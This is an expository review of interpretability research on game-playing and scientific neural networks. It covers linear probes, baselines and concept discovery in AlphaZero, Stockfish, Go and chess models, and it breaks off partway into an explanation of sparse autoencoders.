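# Finding Human-Readable Concepts Inside Game-Playing and Scientific Neural Networks

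## What these networks learn and what it means to find a concept in one

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Some of the networks it studies play board games, and others model parts of nature, such as proteins, genomes and physical systems. Some of these networks outperform every human specialist. They learned this expertise in training, and it is stored in their weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers want to know how much of it they can extract in a form people can understand.

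### A network that teaches itself chess

The best-studied case is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set it against a conventional engine, Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish scored a position by adding up terms that programmers had written by hand (material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and others), each with a tuned weight. Anyone curious about its treatment of king safety could open the source code and read it. AlphaZero's code contains no such line. It has a single function:

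$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a probability for each possible move, and $v$ is the value, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network processes a chess position. The input is an 8-by-8 grid with 119 numbers for each square, which record the current position, the seven before it, castling rights, repetitions and move counts. Twenty layers transform these numbers in turn. Each layer combines a square only with squares close to it, so information about a bishop takes several layers to reach the far side of the board. For a given input, each layer outputs a list of 16,384 numbers, called its activation. Two small output stages turn the last activation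 into the policy and the value.

The network alone evaluates a position without looking ahead, but AlphaZero at full strength also uses Monte Carlo tree search. One simulation starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible moves, favouring those with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the averages of the moves that led there. After some hundreds of simulations (800 a move in the training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied), the program normally plays the most visited move. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the policy as controlling the tree's breadth and the value its depth, because the search can stop at a position and use the network's estimate instead of playing the game out.

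Training joins the two. AlphaZero begins with random weights and plays against itself, choosing every move by search. Each position from those games then comes with a record of how the search spread its visits over the moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and of the final result, $z$. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

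The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the middle term penalises a policy that departs from the search's choices, and the last keeps the weights small. Search guided by the network picks better moves than the network alone, so the policy can keep improving by learning to match the search, and the network learns to judge immediately some of what the search finds by calculation. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. This suggests that much of AlphaZero's strength lies in how it judges a position, which is what interpretability researchers hope to understand.

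### Networks trained on nature

A scientific network also turns its input into activations layer by layer, but it trains on data about the natural world instead of on games against itself. A protein language model receives a chain of amino acids with some hidden and predicts the missing ones. A genome model predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold converts a protein's sequence into three-dimensional coordinates, and training compares these with structures measured in laboratories. A physics model takes the state of a system, such as the positions and velocities of a few planets, and predicts its state a moment later. None of these networks chooses moves, so they have no policy or value in the chess sense, and they usually don't use tree search.

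The difference matters most when someone claims a discovery. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) chose chess partly because people have recorded its theory over a long period, which gives a fair estimate of what humans know, and partly because ideas are easier to test there than at the frontier of science or medicine. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a protein model has neither advantage, and the pattern may be a discovery, an artefact of the data, or something already described in a paper she has not read.

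### What counts as a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it is useful for some task, as the concept of a beak is useful for identifying birds, and it is a unit because it is minimal, containing no irrelevant information. To make this definition testable, they require that one agent can pass a concept to another. A supposed concept counts as useful if example positions for it help a weaker network choose better moves in new positions.

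McGrath and colleagues define a concept much more loosely, as any user-defined function that takes the network's input, a position, and returns a number. The function doesn't have to be useful or even sensible. One example returns 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 if it doesn't. Another returns Stockfish's whole evaluation of the position.

The choice of definition determines what a study can find. A user-defined function is exact, and a computer can use it to label a hundred thousand positions overnight, but someone has to write it first. A search that starts from such functions can therefore find only human concepts, ideas that practitioners already name and use. The "unit of knowledge" definition also allows for novel concepts, which a network uses but practitioners do not have, but it is vague about where one unit ends. For example, Schut and colleagues' method assigned two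 chess puzzles to the same concept, and they concede that what the puzzles have in common is not immediately clear.

### Concepts as directions

Since an activation in AlphaZero is a list of 16,384 numbers, one can treat it as a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The more exposed the king, for instance, the further the point lies along some particular line. If that holds, reading the concept takes no more than a weighted sum,

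$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{c}$ the estimate of the concept. A researcher takes positions with known scores for the concept, fits $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to them, and then checks the estimates on positions that played no part in the fitting. This device is a linear probe. A direction that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as $\mathbf{w}$ here, is a concept vector.

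The probe is deliberately simple, because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. The input already contains everything about a chess position, so a layer can't add information about the board, but it can rearrange that information so that a simple sum can extract the concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted their probes to the raw board as a baseline. If a concept is easier to read from an inner layer than from the input, the network has done some of the computation needed to extract it.

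In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as language models arranging the days of the week in a circle rather than along a line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but defends linear methods as useful approximations. The weak version is a safe assumption, but it is nearly impossible to refute, which makes it less useful as a hypothesis.

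Lee and colleagues recount an example from the board game Othello that shows how easily a probe can mislead. Researchers trained probes to tell black discs from white in a network that had learned from records of games, and the probes were 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The network had been tracking the board, but in terms the researchers had not first tried. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that even a successful probe may separate two classes perfectly without there being one consistent direction along which a researcher could push an activation to change the concept. Schut and colleagues explicitly assume that concepts are represented linearly, and accept that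 they may miss any that are not.

### Two overlapping sets

AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes a conference talk that year by Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google and a co-author of both AlphaZero studies. Kim illustrated the problem with two overlapping circles, H for what humans can represent and M for what machines can represent. Kim placed move 37 in the part of M outside the overlap, which holds what only machines can represent. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played that move in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found it very strange, and it turned the game. Kim's stated aim was to make the overlap bigger.

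Move 37 is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. One surprising move does not show which source produced it. If it came from very deep calculation, there may be no idea behind it that would carry over to another game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suppose that AlphaGo had some general concept behind the move, but add that nobody has yet understood what it was.

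The edges of the circles are also less sharp than the drawing suggests. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would, on careful inspection, differ between people and machines. In their example, the activity of a single unit in a 2017 OpenAI network tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. The unit became known as the "sentiment neuron", which gives the impression that it measures what people mean by sentiment. They would rename the unit as a reminder that the match is partial.

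The machine-only region matters in practice because, as models take over skilled work, fewer people practise it and the know-how may survive only in the models' weights. A machine diagnosis that is more accurate than a specialist's is useful in itself, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the chess study, that doctors could build on the reasons behind it if they received those too. Without those reasons, a profession could depend on expertise that none of its members can state, correct or teach.

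### Three ways to be new

Schut and colleagues count both wholly new ideas and new connections between familiar ideas as superhuman knowledge. That is reasonable, but it means "novel" can cover three rather different claims.

The boldest claim of novelty is that the idea itself is new, so that no combination of existing terms captures it. This is also the hardest claim to establish because, as Schut and colleagues observe, any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have. A more modest claim is that familiar ideas are combined in a new way. Provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns and sacrificing the queen are both old ideas in chess, but in one of AlphaZero's lines the sacrifice works only because of the weakness. Or the ideas and their combinations may all be familiar, and only their relative importance in different situations is new. Material is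 a basic concept in chess, for example, but AlphaZero puts less emphasis on it than human players do.

Researchers can roughly tell whether a network has learned a new ranking of known concepts, a new combination of them, or a wholly new idea by trying to reproduce its judgements from known concepts. If a plain weighted sum reproduces them, but with weights that would surprise an expert, the ranking is new. If rules of the form "this matters only when that is also present" are needed, the combination is new. If something always remains unexplained, the network may have learned a new idea, or the list of known concepts may have been too short. Because the list may be too short, claims of wholly new ideas deserve more suspicion than claims of the other two kinds.

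### Four questions, and one concept to try them on

"The network has learned king safety" could mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest. Four questions keep them separate:

1. **Reading:** can a probe recover the concept from the activations?
2. **Use:** does the network's output depend on it?
3. **Description:** can a person say correctly what it is?
4. **Learning:** can a person acquire it and apply it without the model?

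Whether a concept can be read from a network, and whether the network uses it, are facts about the network, while people's ability to describe or learn the concept is a fact about people. Expertise is legible when a person can state it, check it on new cases and use it unaided, so facts about the network alone never establish legibility. The questions also need separate answers, because a concept may be present in an activation and play no part in the output, as the 2023 preprint notes. A person may also learn from examples something that neither pupil nor teacher can put into words.

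King safety is a good test because chess players have long had a name for it and Stockfish contains a formula for it. The formula takes into account the number and type of enemy pieces attacking squares near the king, the pawns that shelter the king, and penalties such as one for a king on a side of the board without pawns.

McGrath and colleagues trained probes for this formula and many other concepts at every layer of AlphaZero and at many stages of its training. Many of the concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps out of a million. From 64,000 steps on, probes ten layers in accounted for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's total score, which includes king safety as one term. This doesn't show that king safety itself was readable, because a probe can sometimes predict a sum even when one of its terms can't be read.

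The same team tried to predict AlphaZero's value from six of Stockfish's terms. Material contributed to the prediction from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety from 32,000. This suggests that AlphaZero uses king safety, but it is a correlation, and any quantity that tends to accompany exposed kings could produce it. Better evidence requires intervening on the network, by changing an activation or removing a part, to see whether the output changes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports such an intervention in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained the way AlphaZero was. In some puzzles the winning move appeared in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a quieter one. The late layers increasingly favoured safer concepts over aggressive ones, and steering the network against those preferences restored the winning move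 in 71.7 percent of cases. So preferences for safety do affect what Leela plays, but the figure pools several of them and does not isolate king safety.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the McGrath study, looked at 100 games between AlphaZero at 32,000 training steps and AlphaZero at 64,000 before he had seen any of the measurements. He judged that the main difference was in their understanding of king safety in unbalanced positions, where the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. His account fits the period when the probe results and value weights were changing, but it describes the program's play, not its activations. "King safety" can therefore refer to Stockfish's formula, a grandmaster's judgement, or whatever AlphaZero computes. McGrath and colleagues warn that the first two are not equivalent. A correct description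 of what AlphaZero computes would have to predict the network's behaviour in positions where the formula and the grandmaster disagree.

Every club player already understands king safety, so anything left to learn must be how to rank it against other considerations. In one position that Schut and colleagues showed to a grandmaster, AlphaZero's plan included giving up the pawn in front of its own king, against the usual principle that king safety and material come first. The grandmaster had missed the idea and, on seeing it, called the pawn move "not natural". Players could learn from such positions to judge better when an exposed king does not matter. Testing them on new positions without an engine would show whether they had learned this.

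## Probing game networks for concepts that players already have

McGrath and colleagues tried to read 209 human concepts, including king safety, from AlphaZero. They used a linear probe, which is simple enough to work through by hand, and a worked example makes it easier to see which results are informative about the network.

### How to fit a probe

A researcher labels positions, records the network's activations for them at one layer, fits the weighted sum to the labels and scores it on held-out positions, without changing the network.

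For concepts with a numerical score, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z}_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\|\mathbf{w}\|_1+|b|\right)$$

where $\mathbf{z}_n$ is the activation for position $n$ and $c_n$ is its label. The first part is the average squared error. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights and multiplies the total by a small constant $\lambda$, so a weight stays away from zero only if it reduces the error by enough to justify its cost. Most weights end up at exactly zero, which is why such a probe is called sparse. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit the accidents of its training positions.

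The score on held-out positions is

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m(c_m-\hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m(c_m-\bar{c})^2}$$

which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average label, $\bar{c}$. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions no better than the average give 0. For yes-or-no concepts the team fitted a version that outputs a probability, and rescaled its accuracy so that 50 percent counts as 0 and 100 percent as 1.

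In a made-up example, a concept is worth 4 points when an enemy rook attacks the queen along a file and 0 otherwise. The two inputs are $x_1$, which is 1 if the rook stands on the queen's file, and $x_2$, which is 1 if a pawn shields the queen on that file. All four combinations are equally common.

| Rook on file ($x_1$) | Pawn in the way ($x_2$) | True score | Best estimate from the input | Inner unit $h$ |
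|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the best weighted sum of the input is $1+2x_1-2x_2$. It is wrong by one point every time, so its squared errors add up to 4. Always guessing the average of 1 gives squared errors of 12, so $r^2$ is $1-4/12$, or 0.67. Now suppose the network's first layer computes $h=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$. A probe on that layer needs only one weight, $\hat{c}=4h$, and scores 1. (With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty lowers the weight only to 3.98.) The rise from 0.67 to 1 is the evidence that the network computes something about attacks on the queen. A score of 0.67 may look respectable, but it isn't evidence of this because the board alone is enough to produce it.

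### Did the network do the work?

A probe fitted to a trained network should do better than one fitted to the raw board and one fitted to the same network before training. In AlphaZero, the untrained network's random weights already combine the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 new ones, and some of these combinations may be useful to a probe by chance.

Even the raw-board baseline depends on how the researcher builds the probe. The difference in material between the two sides is a weighted sum of the input, with one weight for each kind of piece on each square, so a probe with no penalty could have computed it from the raw board. McGrath and colleagues could read it only after the network was trained, because their penalty left the probe too few weights to count every piece. Their result does show that training gathered the count into a compact form.

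The team also tried to predict random numbers in place of concept values, and the probes scored zero everywhere. This check is weaker than it sounds, because no probe can predict fresh random numbers for positions it has never seen. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a stricter test for language models, called the control task. It gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word recurs, so a sufficiently powerful probe can memorise the labels and apply them to new sentences. If the probe does as well on these labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is little evidence about the network. A chess version could give arbitrary labels to recurring pawn formations. The AlphaZero study has no such test, although its probes are so restricted that memorising would be hard for them.

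### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Of the 209 concepts, 93 came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues chose this old version because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's. They programmed the other 116 themselves, including forks, pins, open files and many details of pawn structure. A few of these recorded whether the human player went on to capture on a particular square.

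The positions came from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive of human play. After removing duplicates, the team drew up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe, 30,000 to choose $\lambda$ and 30,000 for the final score. They fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer and at many stages of training. They showed the results for each concept in a "what-when-where plot", with training steps along one axis and layers along the other. The edges of each plot show the two baselines, the raw board (layer 0) and the untrained network (step 0).

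Many of the plots look alike, with low scores along both edges. Scores begin to rise at around 32,000 steps, and from then on they climb through the early layers and level off by about the tenth. A second training run, from different random weights, gave very similar plots. This is good evidence that AlphaZero learned to compute quantities closely related to many human concepts.

One exception to the levelling-off is the score for whether the opponent threatens mate in one move, which keeps rising through the whole network. Detecting this threat requires considering what the opponent could do next, so McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead even without tree search.

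The probe's errors also suggested that AlphaZero's network looks ahead. The team took the probe for Stockfish's total score and examined the positions with the largest errors. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when an exchange of pieces is under way, so its evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network has to allow for the recapture. The team had fitted the probe to Stockfish's scores, but it read AlphaZero's activations, which reflect this need to look ahead. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage the team examined, so they had not chosen it for its results.

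The probes predicted some concepts poorly even at the best layer, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. A few concepts scored near zero at every layer. Pawn concepts were over-represented among these failures. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to follow them. They give a simpler example, in which the network marks a capturable queen with a positive number at the queen's square. A sparse probe may put weights only on the squares where queens most often stand and miss capturable queens elsewhere. A low score is even harder to interpret for mixed concepts such as Stockfish's "threats", because the network may not compute the threats, or may compute them but rank them differently.

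There is also no score above which a concept counts as present. The team trusted a sharp rise in $r^2$ during training more than any particular value, which seems right, because a rise at least shows that the board alone doesn't explain the score.

### The order in which AlphaZero learned

To predict AlphaZero's value from concepts, McGrath and colleagues used the formula

$$\hat{v}=\tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c}+b\right)$$

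Here $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of concept scores, and $\tanh$ keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When the list held only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, after 128,000 steps the weights had settled close to the values beginners learn (3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen).

The order in which AlphaZero learns subtler concepts is less certain than it first appeared. In the 2021 preprint, Stockfish's "space" term, which counts safe squares in the centre, mattered only late in training. The version published in *PNAS* in 2022 averages over three training runs. In that version, space and material are the first terms to have a measurable weight, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from 32,000. "Imbalance", a bonus for combinations of pieces such as two bishops, ends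 with a weight of about zero. Probes can read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, which is consistent with it playing no direct part in the evaluation. AlphaZero appears to give this old idea much less weight than Stockfish's programmers did.

Opening play changed abruptly in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, AlphaZero's policy spread its probability almost evenly over the 20 legal first moves. Within about 30,000 more steps, it had adopted the two most popular human choices, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. The entropy of its first moves fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86 by the end of training, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Recorded human play instead became more varied, rising from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century.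 The comparison is rough because the human archive starts with fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner.

Different training runs also produced networks with different move preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can answer White's third move with a knight or a pawn, and grandmasters now consider the two about equal. Two of four runs gave the knight move 93 and 89 percent of the probability, while the other two gave the pawn move 89 and 86 percent. Someone who examined only one of these networks could have mistaken its strong preference for a discovery about chess.

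Kramnik's commentary covers the same stretch of training. He thought that AlphaZero at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, which the version at 32,000 steps exploited, winning all 100 of their games. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps he saw a much better sense of which attacks would succeed. The later version sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material. (The journal gives the result of this last match as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the later version, which accounts for only 80 of the 100 games.)

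He also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, the short forcing sequences, before it learned quieter positional play. To test this, he picked ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the team played 1,000 games from each set between successive versions. Training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps raised AlphaZero's Elo, the usual rating of chess strength, by 365 points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. The next doubling raised it by 152 and 123. Both gains were larger in the sharp openings, as he expected, but the differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

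### Stockfish, Go and Hex

Stockfish adopted a neural network in version 12 and kept its hand-written evaluation as an alternative, so the two can be compared within one engine. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used 100,000 positions to probe version 14.1's network at its input and after its first hidden layer. Every concept they tested was easier to read after that layer. The score for "winnable", a term that scales down advantages in endings that are hard to win, rose more than fourfold, while the score for space barely changed.

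Pálsson and Björnsson then estimated how much each hand-written term helps to predict the network's evaluation, averaging the gain in $r^2$ over all the combinations of other terms to which it could be added. Material contributes 0.41, compared with 0.57 for the hand-written evaluation, and king safety contributes 0.02, compared with 0.09. Passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from advancing, contribute slightly more than they do to the hand-written evaluation. The contributions add up to about 0.75, yet the paper also states that a weighted sum of the terms explains less than half of the variation. Either figure leaves much of the network's evaluation unexplained by the hand-written terms.

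The network may still take king safety into account despite the low figure. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly ahead. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. They conclude that the network has learned a better way to judge king safety. That is plausible, but they do not describe the method, which could be a new idea, a new combination of familiar ideas, or the familiar formula with better numbers.

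The Stockfish network also recognised forks, coming promotions and mating attacks without any search. The AlphaZero team had suggested that learning to predict the search's moves pushes a network to look ahead. Stockfish's network outputs only an evaluation, not moves, so predicting moves cannot be necessary for looking ahead.

All of these labels came from programmers. But players often describe positions using ideas that no one has turned into a formula, such as the Go term *sente*, roughly the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took labels from written comments instead. They collected about 10,000 games in which volunteers had commented on weaker players' moves, and noted which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained. Then they fitted probes to predict the terms from the activations of two networks. One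 had learned by imitating recorded games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, was trained much like AlphaZero.

They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, reached 0.91 in both networks. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, reached 0.69 in the imitator and 0.73 in ELF OpenGo. Commentators often leave out what both players can see, which lowers scores like these. The terms were easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the imitator than from an untrained copy of it.

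A few of these successes probably have trivial explanations. *Fuseki* means the opening, so a probe could score its 0.85 on that word by detecting that the board is nearly empty. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms, which Tomlin and colleagues attribute to the fact that it appears alongside real Go concepts. Their finding about depth is harder to explain this way. Probes detected patterns that a simple rule can identify, such as walls of stones, best in early layers, and terms from human comments best in later ones.

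In a 2022 study described by Tomlin and colleagues, Forde and colleagues probed an AlphaZero-style agent for board patterns in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They also used behavioural tests to check whether the agent used these patterns in play. The same researchers found that concepts about finishing a game were clearest in the final layers, and concepts about long-term plans in the middle ones. They also found that concepts appeared in the tree search before the network learned to encode them, as expected if training gradually moves the results of search into the network.

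### Do deep layers turn alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that human chess concepts were harder to detect in a network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. In early layers, their best probes were up to about 85 percent accurate. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. They conclude that the layers responsible for strong play drift towards "alien" representations.

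Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. They report that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percent when probes fitted on standard chess were tested on these positions, and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their detailed results show a smaller drop, which ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the six concepts and three kinds of probe and averages 7.6.

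The small number of labels is part of the problem. The standard positions came from a test suite of 1,500, which includes themes the team did not use, whereas the AlphaZero probes had at least 50,000 positions per concept. A probe with 1,024 weights and so few examples can easily fit coincidences in the data, and it has more trouble as a layer holds more information about other things. On 40 positions, an accuracy of 75 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, nearly the size of the average drop in Chess960. Since all 18 comparisons showed a drop, the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. It might also reflect a difference between the people who labelled the two sets.

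The probes' input may also leak some of the labels. The test suite sorts positions by strategic theme, and two of its themes are the advance of particular pawns. The network takes in a candidate move along with the position, and two of the three probes read only the activation at that move's place in the sequence. If the network has chosen to push a pawn on the a-file, a probe could detect "advance of the a-, b- or c-pawns" from the move itself. Early layers would preserve that clue because they stay close to the input, while later layers would overwrite it as they evaluate the move. This would produce the decline that Lomasov and colleagues observed. It would also lower the scores in Chess960, where the network plays at closer to amateur level and would choose the thematic move less often. Lomasov and colleagues report no baseline fitted to the raw input, which would show how much of the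 85 percent comes from this leakage.

The decline may also be genuine. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar decline for threats and imbalance, whose scores peaked early in the trained network and then fell sharply. They suggested that later layers either use the information and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. A layer just before the output has to represent which move to play, but it needn't preserve every fact that went into the choice.

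One could decide between these accounts directly by probing for arbitrary board patterns that no player would call a concept. If those also become harder to detect in deeper layers, the network is losing detail in general, not human concepts in particular. The Go results point in the opposite direction and the Hex results are mixed, so the word "alien" goes well beyond the evidence. The network's poor play in Chess960 supports the claim that its skill depends on familiar positions much better than the probes do.

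### The same concepts behind good and bad moves

Maia-2 is a chess network built to predict human moves, including mistakes, given the players' ratings. Changing the rating changes its moves but not its weights. In *Playing Dumb* (November 2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues used it to test whether the network's concepts are also weaker when it plays at a lower level. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones, and fitted probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts at each of 11 rating levels.

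The probes averaged about 96 percent accuracy at every rating level. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate on activations produced at the lowest. But Maia-2 played the best move in only 14 percent of the selected positions at ratings below 1200, compared with 89 percent at ratings between 1800 and 1999. So in these positions, a probe can usually detect from Maia-2's activation that a piece is under threat, even when Maia-2 plays a move that loses it.

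This is the clearest demonstration so far that a concept can be easy to read from a network without controlling its output. Jiao and colleagues also ran experiments in which they changed the network, and they argue from the results that the rating alters how Maia-2 uses what it encodes.

Maia-2's design makes the stability of the scores less surprising. An early part of the network processes the board without the rating, and the rating then changes how a later part combines the results, so much of the board description is bound to survive at every level. The concepts are also simple. Of the 172, 128 record whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and Jiao and colleagues left out anything that requires looking several moves ahead. They report no baseline from the raw board or an untrained network, so it is unknown how much of the 96 percent reflects training.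 The contrast between stable scores and changing moves still holds, but "knowledge" has a limited meaning here. A weak human player can also see that a piece is under attack if someone points to the square. Such a player often lacks a feeling for which threat matters most, and the 172 labels do not cover that.

### How the choice of positions shapes the result

A probe learns from any regularity in its training positions, including ones that have nothing to do with the network. McGrath and colleagues found an example in AlphaZero's first layer, where one unit responds to a certain arrangement of pawn, bishop and knight near the centre. It also correlates with rooks standing in the corners, although a first-layer unit cannot respond to squares that far away. This is because the arrangement occurs mostly in openings, before the rooks have moved. A probe for "rooks at home" could therefore succeed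 by using this unit, which carries no direct information about rooks, but it would fail on positions where the correlation does not hold.

Testing a probe on held-out positions does not show whether it relies on regularities in the human games, because those positions come from the same games and contain the same regularities. Chess960 breaks some of them, so it is a good idea for a test, although the existing data are limited. An advantage of human games is that the positions stay fixed while the network trains, so any change in a probe's score must come from the network. However, the probes describe AlphaZero's activations on positions that people reach, which may differ from those it reaches in self-play.

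Balancing the data can also make a probe look more reliable than it is. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues and Jiao's team used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Suppose a certain fork occurs in one position out of a hundred, and a probe is right 90 percent of the time whether the fork is there or not. It scores 90 percent on a balanced test, but in ordinary games only about one in twelve of the positions it picks out would contain the fork. This does no harm when comparing layers, but it matters to anyone who wants to use a probe to tell players what is on the board.

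### Concepts that nobody labelled

Changing the positions cannot reveal concepts missing from the list. Schut and colleagues make a similar complaint about people who study AlphaZero's games by hand, saying that their existing ideas limit what they can find. The list may miss much of what AlphaZero computes. In the AlphaZero plots, most scores stop rising about halfway through the network, so the second half is either choosing moves or computing things that none of the 209 concepts describes.

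McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to look inside AlphaZero without labels. Each of its 20 layers holds 256 non-negative numbers for every square of the board. The team used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each layer's numbers as sums of 36 patterns, with the same patterns for every square in all 10,000 positions. This gave 720 patterns in total. To interpret a pattern, a person looks at which squares it marks in a sample of positions and guesses what those squares have in common.

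A few of the patterns had a clear meaning. One in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away and in one direction. By the third layer, another covered the opponent's full diagonal moves, as expected in a network that passes information only between neighbouring squares. A different third-layer pattern appeared to count the enemy pieces that could move to each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges. One in layer 18 seemed to mark good squares to move to, including one occupied by an undefended queen.

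These readings held up in most of the randomly chosen positions that the team inspected, but the team considered them provisional because it had not tested them numerically or by altering the input. Most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. Thirty-six may have been the wrong number of patterns, or the later layers may no longer keep information about a square at that square's own place in the activation. The patterns may also represent something too complex to recognise without first understanding the earlier layers.

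## Searching for features without labels in biological, physical and chess models

McGrath and colleagues used 36 patterns to summarise the 256 numbers that AlphaZero holds for each square. Most researchers who search without labels now instead allow for many more patterns than the layer has numbers, but let only a few be active at once. The usual argument for this is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to store than units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for several concepts. If that is right, anyone who inspects the units one by one will mostly find mixtures of concepts.

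### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to take activations apart and put them back together. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the network they are studying, whose own weights stay fixed. In the version that MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied to a weather model in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, the two steps are

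$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{b})\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}$$

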